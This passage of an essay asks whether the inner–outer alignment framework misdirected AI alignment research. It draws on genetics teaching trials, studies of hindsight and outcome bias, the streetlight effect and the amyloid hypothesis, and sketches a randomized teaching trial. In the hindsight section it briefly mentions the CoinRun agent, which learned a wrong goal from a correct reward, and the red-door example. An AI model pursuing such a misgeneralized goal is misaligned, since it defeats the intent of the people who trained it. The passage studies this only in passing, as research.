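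Leading Mendelians already knew Weldon's main point. In 1915, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students described a primrose that has red flowers at 20°C and white ones at 30°C. They explained that calling a factor "for" a trait is shorthand for the difference it makes when everything else stays constant. Radick (2020), in *Making sense of Mendelian genes*, argues that people kept taking the shorthand literally, partly because courses start with the simple version. In much the same way, people came to use "inner alignment" without its original condition, that the system plans by an objective. An experiment on a framework should therefore measure what learners take away from it, which may differ from what its most careful texts contain.

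### The Leeds teaching study

Jamieson and Radick (2017), in *Genetic Determinism in the Genetics Curriculum*, tested whether a course built on Weldon's ideas would reduce students' belief in genetic determinism, the view that genes fix what an organism is like more or less regardless of its environment. Jamieson taught the course at the University of Leeds in autumn 2013.

The first lecture covered heart disease. The lecturer showed the students a diagram of things that affect it, including genes, age, diet and smoking, and added the causal links one at a time until they formed a tangle. She then asked the students where in the tangle the "gene for" heart disease might be. The course never mentioned Mendel's peas, and it introduced his patterns of inheritance late, as special cases.

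Twenty-eight second-year humanities students volunteered for this course. The comparison group was 28 first-year biology students taking the university's standard genetics course, which begins with Mendel. Before and after their courses, both groups filled in the same questionnaire, rating statements about the influence of genes and environment. Each answer scored between −2 and +2, and a higher total meant more determinist views.

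| Course | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Weldon | −3.87 | −6.75 |
| Standard | −4.46 | −4.29 |

Only the first of these changes was statistically significant. Both groups improved by about one mark out of 16 on basic genetics, and nobody failed the exam at the end of the Weldonian course, so starting with complexity didn't stop the students from learning.

The study can't show that Weldon's ideas caused the change. The two groups differed in subject, year, teacher and length of course (nine lectures against 33), and students weren't randomly assigned to them. A humanities student who volunteers for extra lectures on genetics may be more willing to change her mind than a biology student taking a course for credit. The groups had similar determinism scores at the start, but in answer to a written question, 54% of the humanities students accepted that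 selection during slavery explains the success of Jamaican sprinters, compared with 17% of the biology students.

The measurement had problems too. Seven biology students never completed the second questionnaire, and they had been less determinist than those who did. The determinism questions had a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the questions on a scale go together, of 0.47, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Jamieson and Radick report a separate significance test for each group's change in determinism, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether the two changes differed. They did not follow up the Weldonian students to see whether the effect lasted. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses and call the results "no more than indicative".

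### Randomized trials of genetics teaching

In *Humane genomics education can reduce racism* (2024), Donovan, Weindling and colleagues ran a much stronger test of a related idea. They measured genetic essentialism about race, the belief that members of a race share a genetic essence that explains their traits. Fifteen teachers in six American states took part, with 1,063 students in 51 classrooms. Each classroom had three weeks of basic genetics, covering Mendel's laws and DNA, and three weeks of what the researchers call humane genomics. In the genomics lessons, students learned that about 95% of human genetic variation lies within geographic populations and only about 5% between them. They also learned that complex traits depend on many genes and on the environment, which are hard to separate because people inherit both.

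Twenty-five classrooms were randomly assigned to start with basic genetics and 26 to start with genomics. Each teacher taught classes in both orders, so better teachers alone could not explain a difference between the groups. After three weeks, the classrooms that had started with genomics scored 0.24 lower on the essentialism scale (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.31), and their students knew more genomics. The same pattern appeared when the classrooms switched.

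The effect was real but small. Donovan and colleagues estimate that one student changes their belief for every 14 taught, or about two in a class of 30. The confidence interval runs from 8 to 131 students, and at 131 a teacher would need more than four such classes to change one student's belief.

Three weeks of basic genetics did not increase essentialism, but this does not show that the Mendelian framework is harmless. The researchers had asked teachers not to discuss racial differences in single-gene diseases such as sickle-cell anaemia, which ordinary courses often include. Earlier trials had found that lessons on those differences can strengthen essentialist beliefs. The trial therefore compared genomics with a version of the usual course that left these lessons out. Donovan and colleagues recommend teaching Mendel's model first and then its limits, the opposite of the order used at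 Leeds. They present this as a prediction. If they are right, the simple framework is a useful stage as long as teaching doesn't end there.

A second trial randomly assigned 1,001 University of California undergraduates to hour-long online lessons with different parts of the genomics material. Essentialism fell mainly because students learned how human genetic variation is distributed, and the lessons on genes and environment mattered less. This complicates the case for Weldon, whose central point was about the environment, though he was concerned with heredity in general and not with beliefs about race. The trial also shows why experimenters should test the parts of a framework separately, because a course can work for reasons its designers didn't expect.

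Students might also have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. Donovan and colleagues tested for this with a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so that nobody can tell which ones. They found no sign of it, but they ran the test before the teaching began, and the lessons could have taught students which answers were welcome.

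The Leeds pilot led to a larger project on American undergraduates, funded by a $1.2 million grant from the US National Science Foundation (University of Leeds, *Pilot study at Leeds in “what if?” or counterfactual history of science*). BSCS, an American science-education organization, planned to compare four lessons on athletic ability in autumn 2022 (BSCS, *Honoring the Complexity of Genetics*). One lesson explained the trait by a single gene, one by many genes and one by a mixture of causes, while the last covered how different genotypes fare in different environments. Because all four lessons were about the same trait, the comparison would have been a much cleaner test of Weldon's emphasis than the Leeds study. The results do not appear to have been published as of October 2026. Two of the project's leaders helped to write a separate lesson that uses Weldon's photograph of peas. Schmid,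 Avena and colleagues (2023) report teaching it to 755 students at five institutions in *Honoring the Complexity of Genetics*. Their report shows that instructors can use the material, but not how students' beliefs would have differed under another lesson.

### From learners to a whole science

Trials like these measure how a framework affects individual learners over a few weeks. Radick thinks the Leeds results also suggest that no intrinsic flaw doomed Weldon's approach, so historians need to explain its defeat by the circumstances of the time.

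The Leeds results give only slight support to this. The course covered DNA, gene regulation and epigenetics, which biologists worked out over the century after Weldon died, so no student in 1906 could have taken it. A classroom can also test only whether a framework's principles are teachable, not whether they would have kept laboratories busy for decades. Radick himself credits Bateson with finding "teachable principles, tractable problems, and technological promise" in Mendel's paper.

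### When a field loses a leading scientist

To learn how whole fields respond, researchers need events they did not arrange. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and used software that finds related articles to map more than 3,000 narrow fields around the papers those scientists had led. They compared these with about ten times as many fields in which a similar eminent scientist was still alive.

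They then compared the change in each field after the death with the change in the comparison fields over the same years. This removes trends that affect both, such as growth in funding. Papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by about 20%, while papers by outsiders, who had never worked with that scientist, rose by about 8%. The total number of papers changed little. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

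Very few of the scientists controlled grants or journals when they died, so they could not have kept many rivals out directly. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader in the field. Fewer outsiders entered when the dead scientist's collaborators held positions of power or the field was tightly knit.

The timing of these deaths had little to do with the state of the science, so this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between fields with and without strong leaders. But losing a leading scientist differs from losing a framework, because the field also loses a competitor, a supervisor and someone who wins grants. Citations measure attention, and work that gets more attention may not be more accurate. The outsiders also entered fields that the dead scientists had often done much to build, so the findings do not show that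 those fields would have done better without those scientists from the start. The findings are equally consistent with leadership that helped at first and then went on too long.

Weldon's case was the reverse, since he was the main critic of the rising framework when he died. Alignment research has no close equivalent of either case. Prominent researchers leave the field or change their minds, but they choose when. If someone left because an approach had stalled, the departure would look like the cause of whatever happened next.

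### Accurate data about a mediocre option

A framework can also steer people by making some work look more promising than other work. Johannes Hoelzemann, Gustavo Manso, Abhishek Nagaraj and Matteo Tranchero studied a simple form of this in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024). The title refers to the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

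An example with invented numbers shows how accurate information can leave a whole group worse off. Five boxes hold prizes of 100, 60, 10, 10 and 10. Four people each choose a box in two rounds, everyone sees what the others find, and people who choose the same box each get its full prize. If nobody knows which prize is where, the four lose nothing by opening different boxes in the first round, and they get 38 each on average. They then have either found the 100 or know that it is in the fifth box, so everyone gets 100 in the second round, for an average total of 138.

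Now suppose someone tells them, truthfully, which box holds the 60. The other four boxes are worth only 32.5 on average, so anyone who explores gives up an average of 27.5 in the first round. A lone explorer has a one-in-four chance of finding the 100, which raises the expected second-round prize from 60 to 70, too little to make up the loss. Each person does even better by letting someone else explore and then using what they find. All four therefore take the 60 twice and end with 120 each. If each had opened a different unknown box, they would have averaged 132.5.

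Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this kind of choice in an online experiment. Compared with having no data, revealing the true value of one option could lower people's payoffs by 17% and make them 54% less likely to find the best option. The harm comes from data about an option that is good but not the best. In the box example, revealing either a 10 or the 100 would help the group. Hoelzemann and colleagues also studied research on the genetic causes of disease and estimated that data on moderately promising genes delayed valuable discoveries by 1.6 years on average, though they treat this result as suggestive.

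This offers another explanation of why alignment researchers might have crowded into one area. Researchers who know the odds spread out in Kitcher's model because they compete for a single prize, but they stay together in the box example because the explorer alone bears the burden of exploring while everyone benefits. A critic who uses this explanation has to show that the inner–outer distinction made it easy to see progress on some problems, and that those problems were worth less than the ones people ignored. The experiment cannot settle the second point for alignment, because its designers knew what every option was worth.

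### A teaching experiment for alignment

Researchers could adapt the genetics trials to alignment, using participants who understand machine learning but have not yet studied alignment. Half, chosen at random, would take a short course that teaches the inner–outer distinction. The other half would take a course with the same length, teachers and examples, but in Shah's plainer terms of feedback and training data. This second group would represent a field that never divided the problem. A third group could learn Turner's chisel view, which would test the distinction against a rival framework.

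Afterwards, each participant would write a one-page research proposal and diagnose a few failures, such as an agent that heads for red objects when it should head for doors. The diagnosis question should be open, such as "What went wrong, and what would you change?" *Addressing the Challenges of Multifactorial Genetics Instruction* reports that pre-medical students were more likely to consider the environment when an exam question explicitly asked about it. Asking whether a failure was outer or inner would similarly prompt participants to use that distinction.

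Judges who don't know which course each participant took would then code the answers. The vocabulary could reveal the course, so an editor should first replace terms like "outer alignment" with plain descriptions. The researchers should fix the coding questions in advance and base them on the complaints. To test Turner's, judges would record whether a proposal depends on finding a reward that is safe for a very capable system to maximize. To test Pope's, they would record whether it involves studying which kinds of training produce which values. If Shah's complaint is right, people who learned the distinction should disagree more about the same failure.

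Suppose 60% of those taught the distinction write a proposal of the first kind, compared with 40% of the others. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For proportions of 0.4 and 0.6, n is about 97. With 28 people in each group, as at Leeds, the chance of detecting that difference would be only about 32%.

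In practice the trial would probably have to be larger:

| Situation | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 40% against 60%, no complications | 97 |
| Participants learn in classes of ten, and classmates' answers are slightly alike (correlation 0.05) | about 140 |
| Judges miscode 15% of proposals at random | about 200 |
| 30% of the comparison group picks up the distinction elsewhere and then answers like those taught it | about 200 |
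| The true difference is only 45% against 55% | about 390 |

Contamination is hard to avoid because the terms appear in introductory courses, podcasts and forum posts, and anyone curious enough to join the trial may look them up. The organizers could screen out people who already know the distinction and ask the rest at the end whether they came across it. But they should still analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, since people who looked for more material probably differ from the rest.

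A course of a few weeks may also be too short to show how a framework affects research. Researchers absorb a framework over years from supervisors, colleagues and funders who share it, so its effect in the field could be large even if the trial finds a small one. The trial could also overstate the effect, if people abandon a beginner's framework once they start doing research. The organizers could check a year or two later which projects the participants had started, but many would have left alignment by then, and the remaining groups might be too small to compare.

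The hardest problem is deciding which proposals are good. Judges who share Turner's views will mark down plans to find a robust reward, while judges who think such a reward is necessary will mark down plans that ignore it. Averaging their marks would hide this disagreement, so it would be better to recruit judges from both sides and report their ratings separately. If both sides rated the proposals from one course lower, neither side could easily dismiss that evidence against the course. If each side preferred the proposals that fit its own view, the trial would still show that the distinction changes what newcomers choose to work on, which is the second link in the critics' causal claim. It would not show whether that change was for the worse.

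## Hindsight bias and judging by outcomes

Anyone who judges the inner–outer distinction today knows roughly what became of alignment research, whereas the judges in a teaching trial would not know what became of the proposals they read. That knowledge is hard to set aside. It can produce hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable a known outcome was, which leads a critic to think researchers in 2019 could have foreseen the trouble. It can also produce outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew. A critic with this bias may accept that the researchers couldn't have foreseen the trouble and still think worse of their choice because of it.

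### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in their own mountains, and the older British commanders were used to plains. The students then estimated how likely each of four endings had been. Some had read only the passage, while others had also read a sentence that presented one of the endings as what had really happened.

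| Ending | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate after reading that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British actually won, but the false endings had much the same effect as the true one. Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

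The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students in one group rated each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers had learned caution only after "sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among those who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. Similarly, a critic who rereads a 2019 paper will find sentences that look like obvious warnings, partly because he now knows what to look for.

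In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an ending to answer as they would have without it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely than students who had never seen it did. In a third, students who knew the ending guessed how others had answered without knowing it, and the gap was 8.7 points. Critics do something very similar when they decide what researchers in 2019 should have realized.

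Fischhoff's groups were small, mostly about 20 students each, but later work gives a better estimate of the effect's size. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If the estimates follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no bias. An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. That correlation converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, close to the 2004 estimate.

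Direct replications are less consistent. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures for the 1975 paper. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Their pooled effect across all comparisons was 0.12. Like theirs, the other failure, from 2024, dealt with depressive symptoms, and its summary is worded so similarly that it may describe the same data.

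Most of the evidence therefore suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest, and that its size depends on the people and the materials, so it can't explain away every criticism. If a careful reader concludes that a flaw was 90% likely to be noticed at the time, hindsight might account for ten or twenty percentage points of that, but probably not seventy.

### Baron and Hershey's heart patient

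Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five experiments on outcome bias in 1988. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions in 15 cases. One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The students rated the decision to operate more highly when they were told it had succeeded than when they were told it had failed, although the decision-maker had the same information either way. The differences were between 0.21 and 0.53 standard deviations.

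Because each student saw several versions, some remembered an earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this by showing each of 692 people only one version. The effect was 0.77 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.10 in the other, about two or three times the average for hindsight bias. Even people who said outcomes should not count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success, though this figure is less certain (0.21 to 1.08).

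A decision's result can sometimes be evidence of how good the decision was. Suppose half of all surgeons choose patients carefully and lose 8% of them, while the other half are reckless and lose 24%. If we know only that a patient died, the chance that the surgeon was reckless rises from 50% to 75%. In Baron and Hershey's case, the reader already knows the risk, so the death shouldn't change their judgment of the decision.

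A framework is more like the unknown surgeon, since nobody can look up its risk of failure. But when the problem is very hard, failure is only weak evidence that the framework was misguided. Suppose alignment would remain unsolved after five years 90% of the time under a sound framework and 97% of the time under a misguided one. If the probability that the framework was misguided starts at 50%, finding alignment still unsolved raises it to only 52%.

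### Three parts of hindsight bias

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three parts. Memory distortion is misremembering what one predicted, inevitability is the belief that nothing else could have happened, and foreseeability is the belief that one saw the outcome coming. Each can distort a verdict on a framework.

Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not. A critic of the inner–outer distinction who felt slightly uneasy about it in 2020 may therefore remember having had a definite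 objection.

Learning about a subject can cause hindsight bias even when nobody reveals the answer to the original question. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate a 2023 experiment by Groß and colleagues, in which people misremembered their earlier estimates after learning the values of similar items. Their estimates for new items also improved. A researcher who has since learned a lot about how training works may therefore understand the inner–outer distinction better but remember her earlier view of it less accurately.

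An outcome seems inevitable mainly because people can explain it, and the better their explanation, the more inevitable it seems. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people can see many causes and many possible effects when they look ahead, but tend to trace a single known outcome back to one cause or a few. "The field divided the problem wrongly and got stuck" is a persuasive explanation of this kind, but it leaves out funding, the available models, the number of researchers and the difficulty of the problem.

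Defenders can make the same mistake after a favourable result. They may see the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, as a success for the idea of inner misalignment. The red-door example from 2019 allowed for both an agent that goes to doors and one that goes to red objects. It was useful for showing that a failure like CoinRun's was possible and worth looking for, but it gave no indication of how often to expect one. People also show hindsight bias about scientific results. Chen and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people judged research findings with or without knowing the results, and found an effect of 0.40 with 608 participants, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

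People's judgments of foreseeability depend partly on self-esteem. Some studies find less hindsight bias after bad outcomes and others find more. Roese and Vohs discuss one possible explanation, which is that people who had control over a failure protect themselves by saying nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders feel clever by saying they knew all along. Supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu, who could do little about his defeat in the 1999 Israeli election, showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. If this explanation is right, people who built their research on a framework will tend to call its faults unforeseeable and outsiders will tend to call them obvious, regardless of how foreseeable the faults were.

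The three parts of hindsight bias don't always occur together. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as closer to what happened than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. So a researcher who admits that a result surprised her may still misremember her forecast.

### Lost hours and untried alternatives

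Former users of a framework seem best placed to say how it set back their work. In his 2024 memo, Turner wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems about power-seeking because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximize reward. At 2,000 hours a year, that is at least a full year of work. He put the total for everyone at tens of thousands of hours, which is at least ten years of work for one person.

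Part of this can be checked, since Turner did publish the theorems, one set of them in *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible, so the topic fits the motive he describes. He is also more credible because he is criticizing his own work. His testimony is decent evidence that a belief about reward influenced what at least one researcher chose to do.

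His explanation of why he chose the project still depends on memory, and by 2024 he had rebuilt much of his view of alignment. Someone who has rejected a framework may exaggerate how much it once influenced them, or play it down out of embarrassment. According to Nir and Far's *Hindsight Bias*, a blog post about a survey of 705 founders of failed start-ups, 77.3% had expected success beforehand, but only 58% later said they had. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, about 400 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories had shifted towards how well they actually did.

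Even a perfect record of his hours would not give the loss, which is

hours spent × (value of an hour on the alternative − value of an hour on the actual work)

Suppose Turner spent 3,000 hours on the theorems, and each hour was worth 80% as much as an hour on whatever he would otherwise have done. He would then have lost the equivalent of 600 hours, not all 3,000. If he would otherwise have worked on another project of the kind he now regrets, he might have lost nothing. The memo gives no estimate of the value of the theorems or of the alternative, and it concerns a belief about reward, not the inner–outer distinction.

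Valuing the alternative is difficult because an approach that nobody tried leaves no record of its failures. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians drag "into prominence the forces which have triumphed" and push the defeated ones into the background. This tendency helps defenders of the distinction, who can say that there was nothing else to do in 2019. But critics can also benefit, since people can still judge an untried approach by what they first expected of it. Suppose new approaches are typically expected to produce ten units of progress and actually produce two. A framework that produced three will look seven units worse than an untried rival, when it was probably one unit better.

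Imagining a different past does not reliably reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that the bias tends to fall when people think about how an event could have ended differently, but can rise when they focus on one cause that would have changed it, as in "if she had trained harder, she would have won." A critic who says that alignment would have gone well if nobody had separated outer from inner alignment is focusing on one cause. The original mistake will seem more obvious to the critic if the explanation is satisfying.

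### Remedies that help

Dated documents are the simplest remedy for faulty memory. Fischhoff and Beyth could detect the change in what people remembered only because they had written estimates from before Nixon's trips. But the documents have to be the original versions. The online text of Turner's 2024 memo now mentions language models of 2026, so at least that passage has changed. Even with the originals, a reader can pick out the passages that later events made interesting. It would be better to choose a sample before reading, such as every introductory alignment syllabus from 2019 to 2021, and code all of it.

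Forecasts recorded in advance are a stricter test because nobody has to interpret them afterwards. A common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A defender who gave a result a 40% chance scores 0.36 if it occurs. If he remembers saying 50%, a shift about as large as the one in Fischhoff's first experiment, he will think he scored 0.25. Writing a forecast down carefully may also help memory, since Roese and Vohs cite evidence that people who think harder about their original answer show less bias later.

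Critics and defenders should also agree on what would count as misdirection before they search the record. Researchers who make choices after seeing their data can introduce bias, especially if they prefer one result, according to *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (2025). Turner set a similar standard in advance in 2022, when he said he would be more pessimistic about his own approach if there were no verified insights within about a year.

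Assessors who don't know the outcome are better still, because they have nothing to forget. In Fischhoff's experiments, telling students to ignore the ending barely helped, and in a 1977 study he found that the bias persisted even when he warned people about it, according to *I knew it all along*. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) report a more encouraging result in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*. They had people make several judgements in a row, and estimates came down again when an instruction to judge from foresight followed one to judge from hindsight. So people can partly correct for the bias, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

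Blind assessors are hard to find for alignment, since anyone qualified to judge a paper from 2019 has heard of modern language models. A study design from medicine offers a way round this. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) gave groups of doctors the same psychiatric case history with one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no adverse incident. Alignment researchers could show groups of assessors the same obscure research plan from 2019, attach a different later history for each group, and ask how visible the plan's weaknesses were at the time. Any difference between the groups must come from the history they were given. The assessors would still know how the field developed, but the size of the difference would give a rough idea of how far to discount their judgement.

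Expertise does not replace blinding. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less hindsight bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who used a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and bias.

The remaining remedy is to explain how a different outcome could have happened. In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians learned which of several diagnoses had been correct and then judged how likely each had seemed beforehand. Those who had to give a reason for every diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, but still showed some. A critic of the inner–outer distinction could explain how it might have led to rapid progress, and a defender could explain how it might have led to none.

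Two or three such explanations are enough. People asked for ten struggle to think of them, take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened, and may end up more biased than before. Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that, overall, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects. They pooled different methods, so ineffective ones could have masked an effective one. Still, arguing the opposite is better used alongside dated records and blind assessors than instead of them.

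### Unreasonable or costly

People who say a framework was a mistake may mean that researchers were unreasonable to adopt it, or that adopting it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey's example of the patient shows how either can be true without the other.

Without the operation, the man can expect to live ten more years. If patients who survive it can expect fifteen, then with an 8% risk of death, operating gives him an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, and less pain, so the decision is reasonable. It remains reasonable even if he dies on the operating table and loses about ten years. Now suppose the risk of death were 60% and the physician knew it. The average falls to 0.4 × 15 = 6 years, so operating would be unreasonable for a patient who mainly wants to live longer, even if he happens to survive and gains five years.

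To show that adopting the inner–outer distinction was unreasonable, a critic can use only what researchers knew or could easily have found out at the time. Later experiments count only if somebody could have predicted their results. To show that the distinction set research back, the critic needs later results and a baseline to compare them with. Using hindsight for this second judgement is learning from experience. Roese and Vohs similarly hold that people should use what they learn afterwards to guide their next decision, but not to judge how skilfully someone else made the last one.

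Turner's memo is mostly about the harm done by mistaken ideas. He called Bostrom's claim about reward nonsense, but also said that foundational texts written ahead of their time are bound to get some things wrong. One participant in the later dispute thought the early view had been reasonable for the planning systems of the mid-2010s. If both are right, Bostrom made a reasonable mistake that wasted a lot of other people's time, and blaming him would do little to prevent the next mistake. Fischhoff thought it unfair and self-defeating to punish people for errors that are inevitable when information is limited, and recommended improving the system they work in. In a research field, that could mean supporting a few people who work outside the main framework, in line with Kitcher's model.

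## The amyloid hypothesis in Alzheimer's research

Some critics of Alzheimer's research make a charge much like Pope's. They say one idea about the cause of the disease took most of the funding and kept researchers away from better ideas. Outsiders can check most steps in this argument because the field has produced decades of papers and several hundred clinical trials.

### The hypothesis and its genetic evidence

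In 1906 the German doctor Alois Alzheimer examined the brain of a woman who had died with dementia. He found sticky deposits, now known as plaques, between the nerve cells, and tangles of fibre. Plaques consist mainly of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta, and tangles of a protein called tau. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the amyloid cascade hypothesis, that amyloid deposits cause everything else in the disease, including the tangles, the loss of nerve cells and the dementia.

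Hardy and Dennis Selkoe had each published a review article with much the same idea in 1991 (Behl, *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis*, 2024). The field would therefore very probably have had the hypothesis even without the 1992 paper.

The best evidence for the amyloid hypothesis is genetic. Cells make amyloid-beta by cutting up a longer protein, encoded by the gene APP. Two other genes, PSEN1 and PSEN2, help make one of the enzymes that cut it. Rare mutations in any of these three genes cause Alzheimer's disease unusually early in life, and laboratory studies show that they raise amyloid levels. Other mutations reduce amyloid deposits and protect against the disease, according to Steinman, Sun and Feng (2021), in *Microvascular Alterations in Alzheimer's Disease*.

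Down syndrome is also evidence for the amyloid hypothesis. People with the condition have a third copy of chromosome 21, which carries the APP gene, and two-thirds of them develop Alzheimer's by age 60. That figure comes from David Schneider-Joseph's essay *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis*. He is an engineer, not an Alzheimer's researcher, but he spent six months studying the literature, and his essay is one of the clearest arguments for the hypothesis.

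These mutations cause less than 5% of Alzheimer's cases. Applying the genetic evidence to the rest requires assuming that early-onset and late-onset Alzheimer's are one disease. Schneider-Joseph thinks they are, because amyloid first appears in the same brain networks in both, and tau then misfolds into the same shape and spreads in much the same order. Behl is more sceptical, because genome-wide studies have linked the common late-onset form to dozens of genes, many of them involved in immunity or processing fats.

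Behl also says the field began to narrow in 1976, when Robert Katzman proposed in an editorial that the early and late forms be treated as a single disease. If so, the narrowing began 16 years before the paper that critics blame for it. The ulcer case had a similar problem with dates, though the amyloid hypothesis could still have made an existing tendency much stronger.

### Grants, journals and careers

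In 2019 the health-news site STAT interviewed scientists who had worked outside the hypothesis. Rachael Neve, whose 1987 research on APP had supported the hypothesis, said that an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers if she wanted more grants. George Perry said a friend on a review panel told him that he had lost a grant because of his criticism of amyloid.

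Ruth Itzhaki had found herpes virus in the brains of people who died with Alzheimer's, and she suspected that infection helped cause the disease. In 2004 she applied for a fellowship meant for unconventional research. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks, but two were dismissive, one of whom called her subject "a fringe topic", and she did not get the fellowship. When Malú Tansey, who studied inflammation, presented her work in 2002, a senior colleague declared that inflammation had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. She later worked mainly on Parkinson's disease.

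These accounts are good evidence for the second link in the charge, that the framework changed what people chose to do. But STAT had sought out people with grievances, and reviewers turn down many proposals for ordinary reasons. An amyloid researcher who lost a grant would not have blamed the amyloid hypothesis. Nikolaos Robakis, another critic, said he had lost grants because of his views, but NIH had funded him continuously. Comparing the success rates of amyloid and non-amyloid proposals of similar quality would be more informative.

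### Ten or fifteen years ahead

Daniel Alkon, a neuroscientist who had spent three decades at NIH, gave the boldest estimate. He told STAT that the field would be 10 or 15 years ahead without the near-total dominance of amyloid as a drug target, but he did not say how he arrived at the number.

Of the four baselines, Alkon's is closest to the one with fewer adherents: the same field, with less of its effort on amyloid. But he also needs one of the neglected ideas to have worked. A rough formula for the loss is

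expected loss = chance that a broader field would have found an effective treatment × years gained if it had

An expected loss of 10 years requires a two-in-three chance that a broader field would have succeeded, if success would have gained 15 years and failure nothing. That is a lot of confidence in treatments nobody had shown to work. Alkon had a reason to be confident, since he had left NIH and later co-founded a company to develop one of them, bryostatin, a compound meant to restore connections between nerve cells. Raymond Tesi, whose company was developing an anti-inflammatory drug, put the loss at about five years.

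Two leading supporters of the hypothesis disagreed about whether more openness to other ideas would have brought the field further. Paul Aisen rejected that claim. Selkoe had no doubt that broader research would have helped, but he blamed NIH for spending too little on Alzheimer's. He was comparing the field with a better-funded one, in which researchers could have pursued other ideas without taking anything from amyloid research. He can therefore agree with Alkon that neglect of other ideas slowed progress and still deny that amyloid researchers caused that neglect.

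### How much went to amyloid

Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, sorted 497 trials by the kind of drug they tested. All were phase 2 or phase 3 trials, the later stages of testing in patients, and ended between 2010 and May 2026. His tallies are useful, but the journal labels the article an opinion piece and he is its only author, so it should count for less than a systematic review. The other figures below come from Tesi, Steinman and colleagues (who cite an earlier review for the share of trials), and Undark's *Why Alzheimer’s Scientists Are Re-thinking the Amyloid Hypothesis* (which takes the NIH figure from the journal *Science*).

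| What is counted | Amyloid's share |
|---|---|
| Clinical trials up to 2019 | about 22% |
| Phase 2 and 3 trials that ended in 2010–2026 | 31% |
| The same trials, without drugs that only treat symptoms | 38% |
| NIH spending on Alzheimer's in 2021–22, counting every project that mentions amyloid | about 50% |
| All spending in 2015 by NIH, companies and foundations (Tesi's estimate) | 90% |
| Twelve very large trials that sponsors stopped | 92% |

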